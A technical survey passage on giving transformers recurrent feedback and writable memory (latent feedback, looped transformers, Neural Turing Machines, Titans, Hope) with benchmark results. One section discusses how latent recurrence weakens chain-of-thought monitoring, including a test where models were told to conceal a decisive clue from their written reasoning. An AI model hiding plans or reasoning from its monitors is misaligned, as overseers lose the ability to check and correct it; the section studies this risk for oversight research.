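The largest full-bandwidth model has a billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. The table compares two ordinary transformers of similar size with a version that took 1.5 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model on the same text. All three had further training to follow instructions. In the two coding scores, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts works.

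| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

With the same weights, turning the feedback on helped on every test, though before the instruction training it gave no consistent benefit on MATH-500. The feedback also often shortened the model's written reasoning, as expected if the hidden vector carries some intermediate results. This effect was weaker after instruction training, perhaps because the training examples came from ordinary models that write everything out.

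The comparison with the ordinary 400-billion-token model does not use equal amounts of computation. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, made an equal-computation comparison for a similar design, using models of 60 to 778 million parameters. When text was plentiful, at 400 different tokens per parameter, the feedback model needed 44% to 48% less computation to match the loss of an ordinary transformer of the same size whose budget allowed two passes through its text. When text was scarce, at 12.5 tokens per parameter, the feedback model needed 8% more.

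The advantage disappears if the model's size can vary. According to the formula fitted to the results, feedback helps as much as adding 10% to 19% more parameters, but it requires 20% to 27% more training computation. A slightly larger ordinary transformer would therefore predict text better with the same training computation. The feedback model would still take fewer resources to run after training, because it has fewer parameters and a smaller cache.

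### What the feedback does for state

The full-bandwidth transformer does not give a model mutable state, as *Full-bandwidth transformer* acknowledges under the words "No mutable register". The model adds each new vector to the cache without overwriting the older ones. The feedback lets more information pass from one token's computation to the next, but it does not lengthen the longest chain of computation a model can perform while writing, since written reasoning already adds a full pass for every token.

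The more serious limitation is in how the model reads a prompt. In its standard mode, it reads the prompt in one ordinary pass and uses feedback only once it starts to write. If the prompt contains a thousand swaps, the model has 24 layers to process them, the same as a transformer without feedback. Reading the prompt a second time doubles this to 48.

In the tests on state, with feedback on the last few tokens, the early layers contained information about a value set at the start of the sequence that they mostly lacked without it. This shows that late results reach early layers, as intended. But the tests only require the model to carry one value along or find the latest of several, as the first section described, so they do not show that it can follow updates that depend on earlier ones.

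The training procedure gives another reason for doubt, because on ordinary text the vectors stopped changing after about three passes. If the model were using the feedback to carry a long chain of updates, each depending on the last, the vectors should have needed many more passes to settle. The model therefore probably learned to use the feedback for context from nearby tokens rather than for a long-running calculation.

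### Feedback between middle layers

Other groups feed back a vector from the middle of the network, where they expect more of the abstract reasoning to happen. *T^2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) passes a vector from a later middle layer at one token to an earlier middle layer at the next. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reuses a high layer's vector in a similar way.

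Cai and colleagues tested state tracking and recall in one task. The model receives a list of all 120 orders of five objects, each paired with a random four-letter string, followed by a series of shuffles. After each shuffle, it must give the current order and its string. A four-layer transformer with feedback was nearly perfect up to 32 shuffles, the longest training length, and still got some answers right at longer lengths. An ordinary four-layer transformer and an LSTM failed to learn the task, even with more than twice as many training steps.

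Four layers that merge shuffles in pairs can cover only 16 shuffles, so the feedback model exceeded that limit. But its training used 16 passes through the recurrent layers, or 64 layers of computation, which is more than enough for 32 shuffles. The result is good evidence that feedback can combine tracking with lookup, and only weak evidence that it can track a state indefinitely.

On ordinary language tasks, recurrence in about 20% of the layers often worked better than recurrence in all of them. Cai and colleagues also added the feedback path to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on mathematics. It scored 39.9% on GSM8K, compared with 35.8% for the same model with the same extra training but no feedback.

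Mozer and other researchers have tried adding feedback to a model without changing its weights. Their method, Recirculation, scales a deep layer's vector to match a shallower layer's and mixes the two. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) examines whether to copy the whole deep vector, since the useful part may be only what the deeper layers added.

### Training on the full sequence

The Recurrent Looped Transformer gives up parallel training for part of the network. An encoder of ordinary transformer layers processes all the known tokens in parallel and stores a cache. A decoder then processes the text one token at a time. Its input combines the encoder's result for the current token with the decoder's own final vector from the previous token. The decoder can look up anything in the encoder's cache, but it keeps only a short window of its own recent work. Its final vector therefore serves as a state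 that it replaces at every token, while it never changes the encoder's cache.

Zhang (2026) proposed the design in September in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, writing that gains in reasoning and efficiency "remain to be established". In an October paper of the same name, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the design on small algorithmic tasks, comparing an ordinary eight-layer transformer with five ways of dividing eight layers between encoder and decoder. The table gives the average of three runs for the division that did best on each task.

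| Task | Longest training length | Test length | Transformer | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off switch | 40 | 256 | 50.1% | 100% |
| Swaps of five objects | 32 | 256 | 0.85% | 97.3% |
| Arithmetic with remainders | 39 | 63 | 33.2% | 93.4% |
| The same with brackets | 40 | 64 | 46.7% | 68.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on the switch, about 0.8% on the swaps and 20% on the arithmetic. On the swaps, the model with four decoder layers almost always got the final order right at eight times the training length, but with one decoder layer it was close to guessing. Picking the best of five divisions after seeing the results makes the design look somewhat better than it is, but hardly by enough to explain gaps this large.

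Removing the feedback reduced the scores on the switch and the swaps to near guessing in every division, which is strong evidence that the feedback caused the gains. Updating the feedback only once every four tokens made training about 2.3 times as fast. With this change, the four-plus-four model still got 99% on the switch at 64 steps, but its score on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. Within each group of four swaps, the decoder could no longer build on its latest result, so it had to combine the swaps some other way.

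At 512 swaps, the best model's average accuracy fell to 56%, and the three runs varied widely. When each token could be any shuffle of five objects instead of a single swap, accuracy stayed near chance, much as Grazzi and colleagues found for DeltaNet. Feedback also didn't help with adding long numbers.

These experiments test state tracking much more directly than the language benchmarks for the full-bandwidth transformer. But the models have fewer than 30 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues did not test them on ordinary text. Larger models would be slow to read long prompts. The September report describes a model with 48 encoder and 48 decoder layers. To read a prompt of 100,000 tokens, its decoder would have to run 4.8 million layers one after another, whereas an ordinary 96-layer transformer would run 96. The hardware could process many separate prompts at once, but this would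 not shorten the sequence of steps for each prompt.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Safety researchers value written reasoning because people or another model can check it for misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that checking it could be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. In an ordinary transformer, a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through text. With feedback, a 48-layer decoder has a hidden path of 48,000 layers after 1,000 tokens, and none of the reasoning along it has to be written out.

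Mozer and colleagues object to written reasoning, but reasoning in hidden vectors is harder to monitor. Silently tracking how two characters in a novel are related poses little safety risk, but a vector that can carry this information can also carry a plan that the model's overseers would want to see. *Full-bandwidth transformer* acknowledges that its design has this problem and suggests building probes that read the hidden vectors directly.

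In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. As Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

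According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), Pachocki also said that the chain of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4. If so, looping has added only limited hidden computation per token. Feedback from token to token would be a larger change, because the chain of hidden computation would keep growing with the length of the text.

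OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but the cause is disputed. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, argues that Astra needs to write out less reasoning because it is a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes, not because it loops. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

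A direct test gives some support to both sides. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gave models problems with a decisive clue, told them to conceal it, and checked whether their written reasoning still revealed that they had used it. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran eight loops instead of four, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science problems. The trends in other subjects were weaker or different. Yet looped models were not substantially harder to monitor than ordinary models of the same size or depth.

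Hidden reasoning may also grow without any change to the architecture. OpenAI says that Astra became harder to monitor because it is more capable, not because of recurrent depth or other architectural changes. A model without feedback would still have to write down very long chains of reasoning, but a stronger model could complete shorter ones in a single pass without writing them down. Probes are an uncertain substitute for written reasoning, since a probe finds only what it was trained to detect.

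## Can a model learn to write to its own memory?

A transformer with feedback can pass a result from its last layer to its first, but it still stores that result by adding to its cache. Other networks have a memory separate from the record of tokens and learn when to change its contents. That memory can be a table with many rows, a few vectors that the model rewrites after each stretch of text, or the weights of a small network that keeps learning while the model runs.

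### Erasing and adding in a table

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a neural network, called the controller, to a table whose rows each hold a vector. A computer would write to exactly one row. Training by small adjustments needs smoother operations, so the controller instead spreads its focus over all the rows, using weights that add up to one. Reading returns the weighted average of the rows, much as attention does. Writing erases old content and then adds new content:

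$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \odot (1 - w_t(i)\, e_t) + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

Here $M_t(i)$ is row $i$ after step $t$, $w_t(i)$ is the weight on that row, and $a_t$ is the new content. The vector $e_t$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much to erase, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

Suppose one row holds x = 4, another holds y = 7, and the program sets x to 2.

| Weights on x and y | Erase | x afterwards | y afterwards |
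|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 4 × 0 + 2 = 2 | 7 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 7 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 4 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 | 7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5 |

Only the first write is correct. Without the erase, the memory adds the two values, as linear attention does. With a blurred focus, some of the old x remains and y changes too. After ten blurred writes, y would be about 3.7, although the program never wrote to it.

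The controller can find a row by its content or by its position. Graves and colleagues include position because a variable can hold any value, so the controller needs an address for it that doesn't depend on that value. The controller moves between neighboring rows by shifting its weights, which blurs them. In their example, a shift spreads the weight on one row over three, as 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The controller reduces the blur by raising the weights to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1. Squaring brings the middle weight back up to 0.97.

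The controller also receives what it has just read, so it can base a write on a stored value. It can copy b into a, or swap them by reading both and writing each into the other's row. A single delta-rule layer can't copy b into a, because its update depends only on the current token.

The differentiable neural computer is a later version with more control over its table. At each step, its controller decides whether to write, and whether to use an empty location or update an existing one (Wayne and Graves, 2016, *Differentiable neural computers*). It can also free locations it no longer needs, and it keeps links that record the order of writes.

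### What these networks were tested on

The first Neural Turing Machine learned copying, sorting and associative recall from examples. A follow-up, *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks* (Aleš, 2016), reports highly accurate copies of sequences six times as long as those in training. Copying shows that a network can write items in order and find them again, but it doesn't require changing them once they are stored.

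The differentiable neural computer came closer to state tracking. One task gave it a description of the London Underground and asked where a traveler who started at Bond Street would be after riding one stop on the Central line, four on the Circle line and two on the Jubilee line. This requires tracking state because the current station changes with every stop, but the map in the table stays the same, and the network can keep the current station in its controller. In another task the network moved colored blocks to reach a goal, and the table could hold a separate routine for each possible goal. Neither task requires the network to correct something already in the table.

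### Why they were hard to train and scale

The controller's next action depends on what it has read, so training has to go through a text one token at a time. Aleš names two further problems: the error signal has to travel back through every step, which makes the network very deep during training, and every step accesses the whole memory.

*Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) describes each write as a decayed copy of the previous table plus the new content. A table of 10,000 rows with 64 numbers each holds 640,000 numbers. If the software keeps the copy made at each token for the backward pass, a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 640 million numbers.

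Learning what to write is also difficult. Tang and Xie point out that the network must learn both how to update its controller and when to erase or modify the table, which often makes its behavior fragile on long sequences. Part of the difficulty is probably that a write doesn't help until the network has also learned to find the right row later.

Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, found a simpler cause of instability. Small weights raised to a large power can all round to zero, and the rescaling step then divides by zero. They avoid this by calculating with logarithms.

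They also built a version that trains in parallel. Its controls depend only on the current token, and it finds rows only by shifting left or right. Shifts can be combined without knowing the starting row, since two one-row shifts to the right always make a shift of two. This made it up to ten times as fast as the standard version. Both versions reached perfect accuracy on every problem in a set that included state tracking, even at input lengths not seen in training.

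The models in these tests could use their earlier output tokens as input, so the scores don't isolate what the table can do in one pass. The parallel design also gives up the ability to write back what it has read. One layer can set x to a value given in the text, but it can't copy y into x, because the new content comes from the current token alone. Faria and Candido Junior argue that the design can still represent equivalent computations.

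### Rewriting a memory after each segment

Updating the memory less often takes less computation. The Recurrent Memory Transformer divides a text into segments and adds a few memory vectors to each one. The tokens can attend to the incoming memory, and the model's output at the last memory positions becomes the memory for the next segment. In a block-recurrent transformer, a layer keeps its own state vectors and updates them after each block of tokens.

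If the incoming memory records x = 4, and the segment sets x to 9 and then adds 1, the outgoing memory can record x = 10. The old vectors are no longer available, so later segments can't retrieve the 4 by mistake.

This kind of memory also avoids the limit on fixed-depth transformers described in the second section. A fixed-length segment contains a limited number of updates, which a large enough transformer can process in one pass. The memory then carries the result to the next segment, so the model can process more segments without more layers.

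This design makes memory easy to revise but hard to preserve, because the model replaces every memory vector at each handover and must copy forward any information it needs later. If a fact has a 99% chance of surviving each handover, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them.

The error signal that teaches this copying has to travel a long path. Suppose a 24-layer model reads a text of 8,192 tokens in 16 segments. If the answer to a question in the last segment is in the first, the error signal must pass back through 15 handovers and hundreds of layers, and the software must keep the intermediate results of every segment. Cutting the signal off after a few handovers saves computer memory, but the model then gets no direct training signal for keeping a fact longer than that.

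The whole text takes 16 × 24 = 384 sequential layers, compared with 24 for an ordinary transformer and 196,608 for one with feedback at every token. Mozer and colleagues recommend this kind of coarse recurrence for that reason. They also cite work that updates the memory after each sentence instead of after a fixed number of tokens.

The other limit is the size of the memory. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) reports that the Recurrent Memory Transformer compresses the whole past into 16 vectors. At 1,024 numbers per vector, the memory holds 16,384 numbers, about as many as one attention layer of Olmo 3 stores for eight tokens. This could be plenty for a changing state, since 500 variables with 1,000 possible values each need only about 5,000 bits. But it can't hold a book word for word, and the model has to decide what to keep before it sees the question.

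### Learning while reading

The weights of a small network can also serve as a memory. Test-time training layers store information in these weights by training the network on the text as the model reads it.

Titans, a family of models from Google, uses this idea to store pairs of keys and values. For each token the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and measures how badly the memory network $M$ currently predicts the value from the key:

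$$\ell = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

It then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce this error. Behrouz and colleagues call the size of that correction "surprise", because a pair that the memory already predicts well causes almost no change. Ordinary training happens in an outer loop, which learns how to compute useful keys and values and how strongly to update the memory.

The simplest memory network is a single matrix. Suppose it returns 4 for the key of x, the key has length 1, and the text now sets x to 2. A step of size $\theta$ moves the answer from 4 to $4 - 2\theta(4 - 2)$. With $\theta = 0.5$ the answer becomes 2, but with $\theta = 0.05$ it only falls to 3.8. This is the delta rule again, with $\beta = 2\theta$. Titans usually uses a deeper network, which can store more complicated relationships. That network has no separate place for x, so correcting one answer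 can change others.

The full rule has two more parts:

$$M_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\, M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ fades everything in the memory and can clear it completely. The momentum term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ repeats part of the previous correction, so a surprising event keeps affecting the memory for a while. This can corrupt a value that was just overwritten. If the stored value of x has just changed from 4 to 2 and $\eta$ is 0.5, the next step subtracts another 1, leaving x at 1 even if the next token has nothing to do with x. The model can prevent this by setting $\eta$ to zero, but it has to learn when to do so during training.

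### When several updates fall into one chunk

Updating a network after every token would be slow, so Titans processes tokens in chunks. It calculates all the corrections in a chunk from the weights at its start, so the hardware can compute them in parallel.

This can also break an overwrite. Suppose x is 4 at the start of a chunk that sets it to 2 and then to 9. With $\theta = 0.5$ and no momentum or fading, the first correction is 2 − 4 = −2 and the second is 9 − 4 = 5. Adding both to the memory gives 4 − 2 + 5 = 7 instead of 9. The second correction should have started from 2, but both are calculated from the value at the start of the chunk. Some versions of Titans run attention over the segment before writing to the memory, which could compensate because attention has access to both assignments.

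Behrouz and colleagues state a theorem that Titans can solve problems beyond TC0, and so can track state in ways transformers can't. Their experiments cover language modeling, common-sense questions, DNA, forecasting and recall over long texts, but don't test this claim. The table shows how often models found one item hidden in 16,000 tokens of other text.

| Model | Hidden passkey | Hidden number |
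|---|---|---|
| Test-time training layer | 88.4% | 4.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| Titans, memory only | 96.2% | 80.2% |
| Titans, memory and attention | 98.4% | 97.4% |

These are large gains for models of this kind, but the hidden item appears once and never changes.

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Google's Titans model from its description because the code had not been released, filling in several missing details themselves. When guessing hidden words in news articles, their version was right 5.51% of the time with the memory and 5.23% without it, compared with 5.58% for an ordinary model with similar training. On film recommendations, reading in chunks lowered the model's ranking score to 0.34, and adding the memory raised it to 0.44, just below the 0.45 of an ordinary model. The models were small and their chunks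 short, so this is weak evidence about Titans at full size.

The last experiment by Di Nepi and colleagues bears more directly on learning during use. They froze the rest of the model and let only the memory keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes made them worse. They suggest that the frozen parts no longer matched the changing memory. Similarly, in Wu and Shomali's experiment with boxes, described in the first section, the cache held information about a swap, but the model could use it only after being trained to read it.

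### Fast and slow memories in Hope

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. A transformer has only the two extremes, attention that takes in every new token and feedforward weights that never change after training. The paper's Hope model adds speeds in between with a chain of small networks, some of which update often and others rarely.

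Three such networks might update every 16, 512 and 2,048 tokens. When new text pushes a fact out of the fastest network, a slower one may still have it. This helps prevent forgetting but could make facts harder to revise. If x changes from 4 to 2, the fastest network may already store 2 while the slower ones still store 4. The rest of the model then has to learn which value to use, much as an agent does when a search returns both an old policy and its replacement.

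Hope also uses a Titans-style memory with a better update rule. In the simplest case, with a matrix memory and a loss that rewards only agreement between the memory's answer and the new value, the rule is

$$M_t = M_{t-1}(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \eta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

where $\eta_t$ is now the step size. (The paper prints a minus sign before the last term, but the loss it defines gives a plus.) This is nearly the GDN rule. The erase acts on the latest memory and not on the one from the start of the chunk, so with $\alpha_t = \eta_t = 1$, x goes correctly from 4 to 2 to 9. The model still reads from the memory as it stood before the chunk, so the 9 becomes available only in the next one.

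Unlike the Titans experiments, those for Hope directly test whether models can track changing state. The models had to recognize strings that follow a rule. One rule, parity, depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which is the same problem as the light switch in the second section. Two others require a pattern to repeat a whole number of times.

| Model | Parity, training lengths | Parity, longer strings | Repeating patterns, both lengths |
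|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet | 98.2% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hope | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hope matches the LSTM here and, unlike the LSTM, trains in parallel. Grazzi and colleagues got perfect scores on the light switch from both Mamba and DeltaNet by allowing negative eigenvalues. But these rules need only a counter or a short cycle, and the order of the updates hardly matters. None of them requires a model to swap two values, or to replace one named value and leave the others alone.

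### Why good recall doesn't show revision

A transformer never overwrites its cache, and it is very good at finding hidden items. In the Hope experiments, the transformer found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens 94.2% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Hope. On parity with longer strings, the transformer scored 0% and Hope scored 100%, so being good at finding hidden items doesn't guarantee being good at parity.

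Linear attention is an even simpler example. When a fact changes, it adds the new value to the old one instead of replacing it, but a test in which each fact appears only once can't reveal this fault.

Some recall tests reward a memory for not overwriting. RULER includes a task in which one key has several values and the model has to list them all. A memory that correctly replaced each old value would keep only the last one. Hope scored 11.4% on this task at 16,000 tokens and the transformer scored 21.5%, but the gap doesn't measure how well they track state.

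BABILong is a better test in this respect. It scatters the sentences of short stories through long books, and some of its questions ask where a person or an object is after several moves. Behrouz and colleagues report in *Nested Learning* that Hope kept its accuracy up to 10 million tokens after training on the task. Titans and an extended version of the Recurrent Memory Transformer did about as well up to about 1 million tokens, then lost accuracy quickly. Without that training, small models, including Hope, can do much worse.

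These results show that a model with a fixed-size memory can ignore a very large amount of irrelevant text. They are weaker evidence that it can revise what it has stored, because each story has few moves and the text names each new place. A model that kept every sentence could answer by finding the latest relevant ones.

A proper test would keep the text length constant and vary how often each value changes. It would check that the model returns the new value instead of the old one and leaves other values unchanged. It would also include updates that depend on the old value, such as additions and swaps. StateBench and the register test in *Full-bandwidth transformer* already cover parts of this, and either could be run on Titans or Hope.

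### Forgetting, cost and many users

Behrouz and colleagues call forgetting a natural consequence of compression, because a network of limited size has to give up old information to make room for new, and they don't claim that Hope has solved it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) argues that Hope only postpones forgetting, since moving knowledge to slower networks without compressing it uses the same capacity. The paper also notes that this process strengthens whatever the model recalls repeatedly. If so, an outdated fact that the model has often used might be harder to replace than one it has rarely needed. The paper proposes a separate phase, modeled on sleep, in which the model consolidates what it has learned.

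Training speed is less of an obstacle than it was for the Neural Turing Machine. In *Titans*, the memory trained slightly more slowly than Mamba-2 and GDN, and each extra layer in the memory network slowed it further. But the largest model in *Titans* had 760 million parameters, and the largest trained from scratch in *Nested Learning* had 1.3 billion. Neither paper shows how stable the inner updates are in a model hundreds of times larger.

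A company can serve all its users with one copy of a transformer's weights and a separate cache for each conversation. If some of the weights change as the model reads, each conversation needs its own copy of those weights.

If a layer's memory network has two matrices of 1,024 by 4,096 numbers, it holds about 8.4 million numbers. An attention layer in Olmo 3 caches about 2,000 numbers per token, so its cache reaches that size after roughly 4,000 tokens. The updated weights would therefore save memory only in conversations longer than that. The hardware would also have to load different matrices for each user and calculate corrections while the model runs, which a transformer doesn't require.

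Overwriting also makes it harder to return to an earlier state. If a user edits an earlier message, a transformer can drop the cache entries from that point on and continue. A model that has overwritten its memory needs a copy that the software saved before that message, or it has to reread the conversation from the start.
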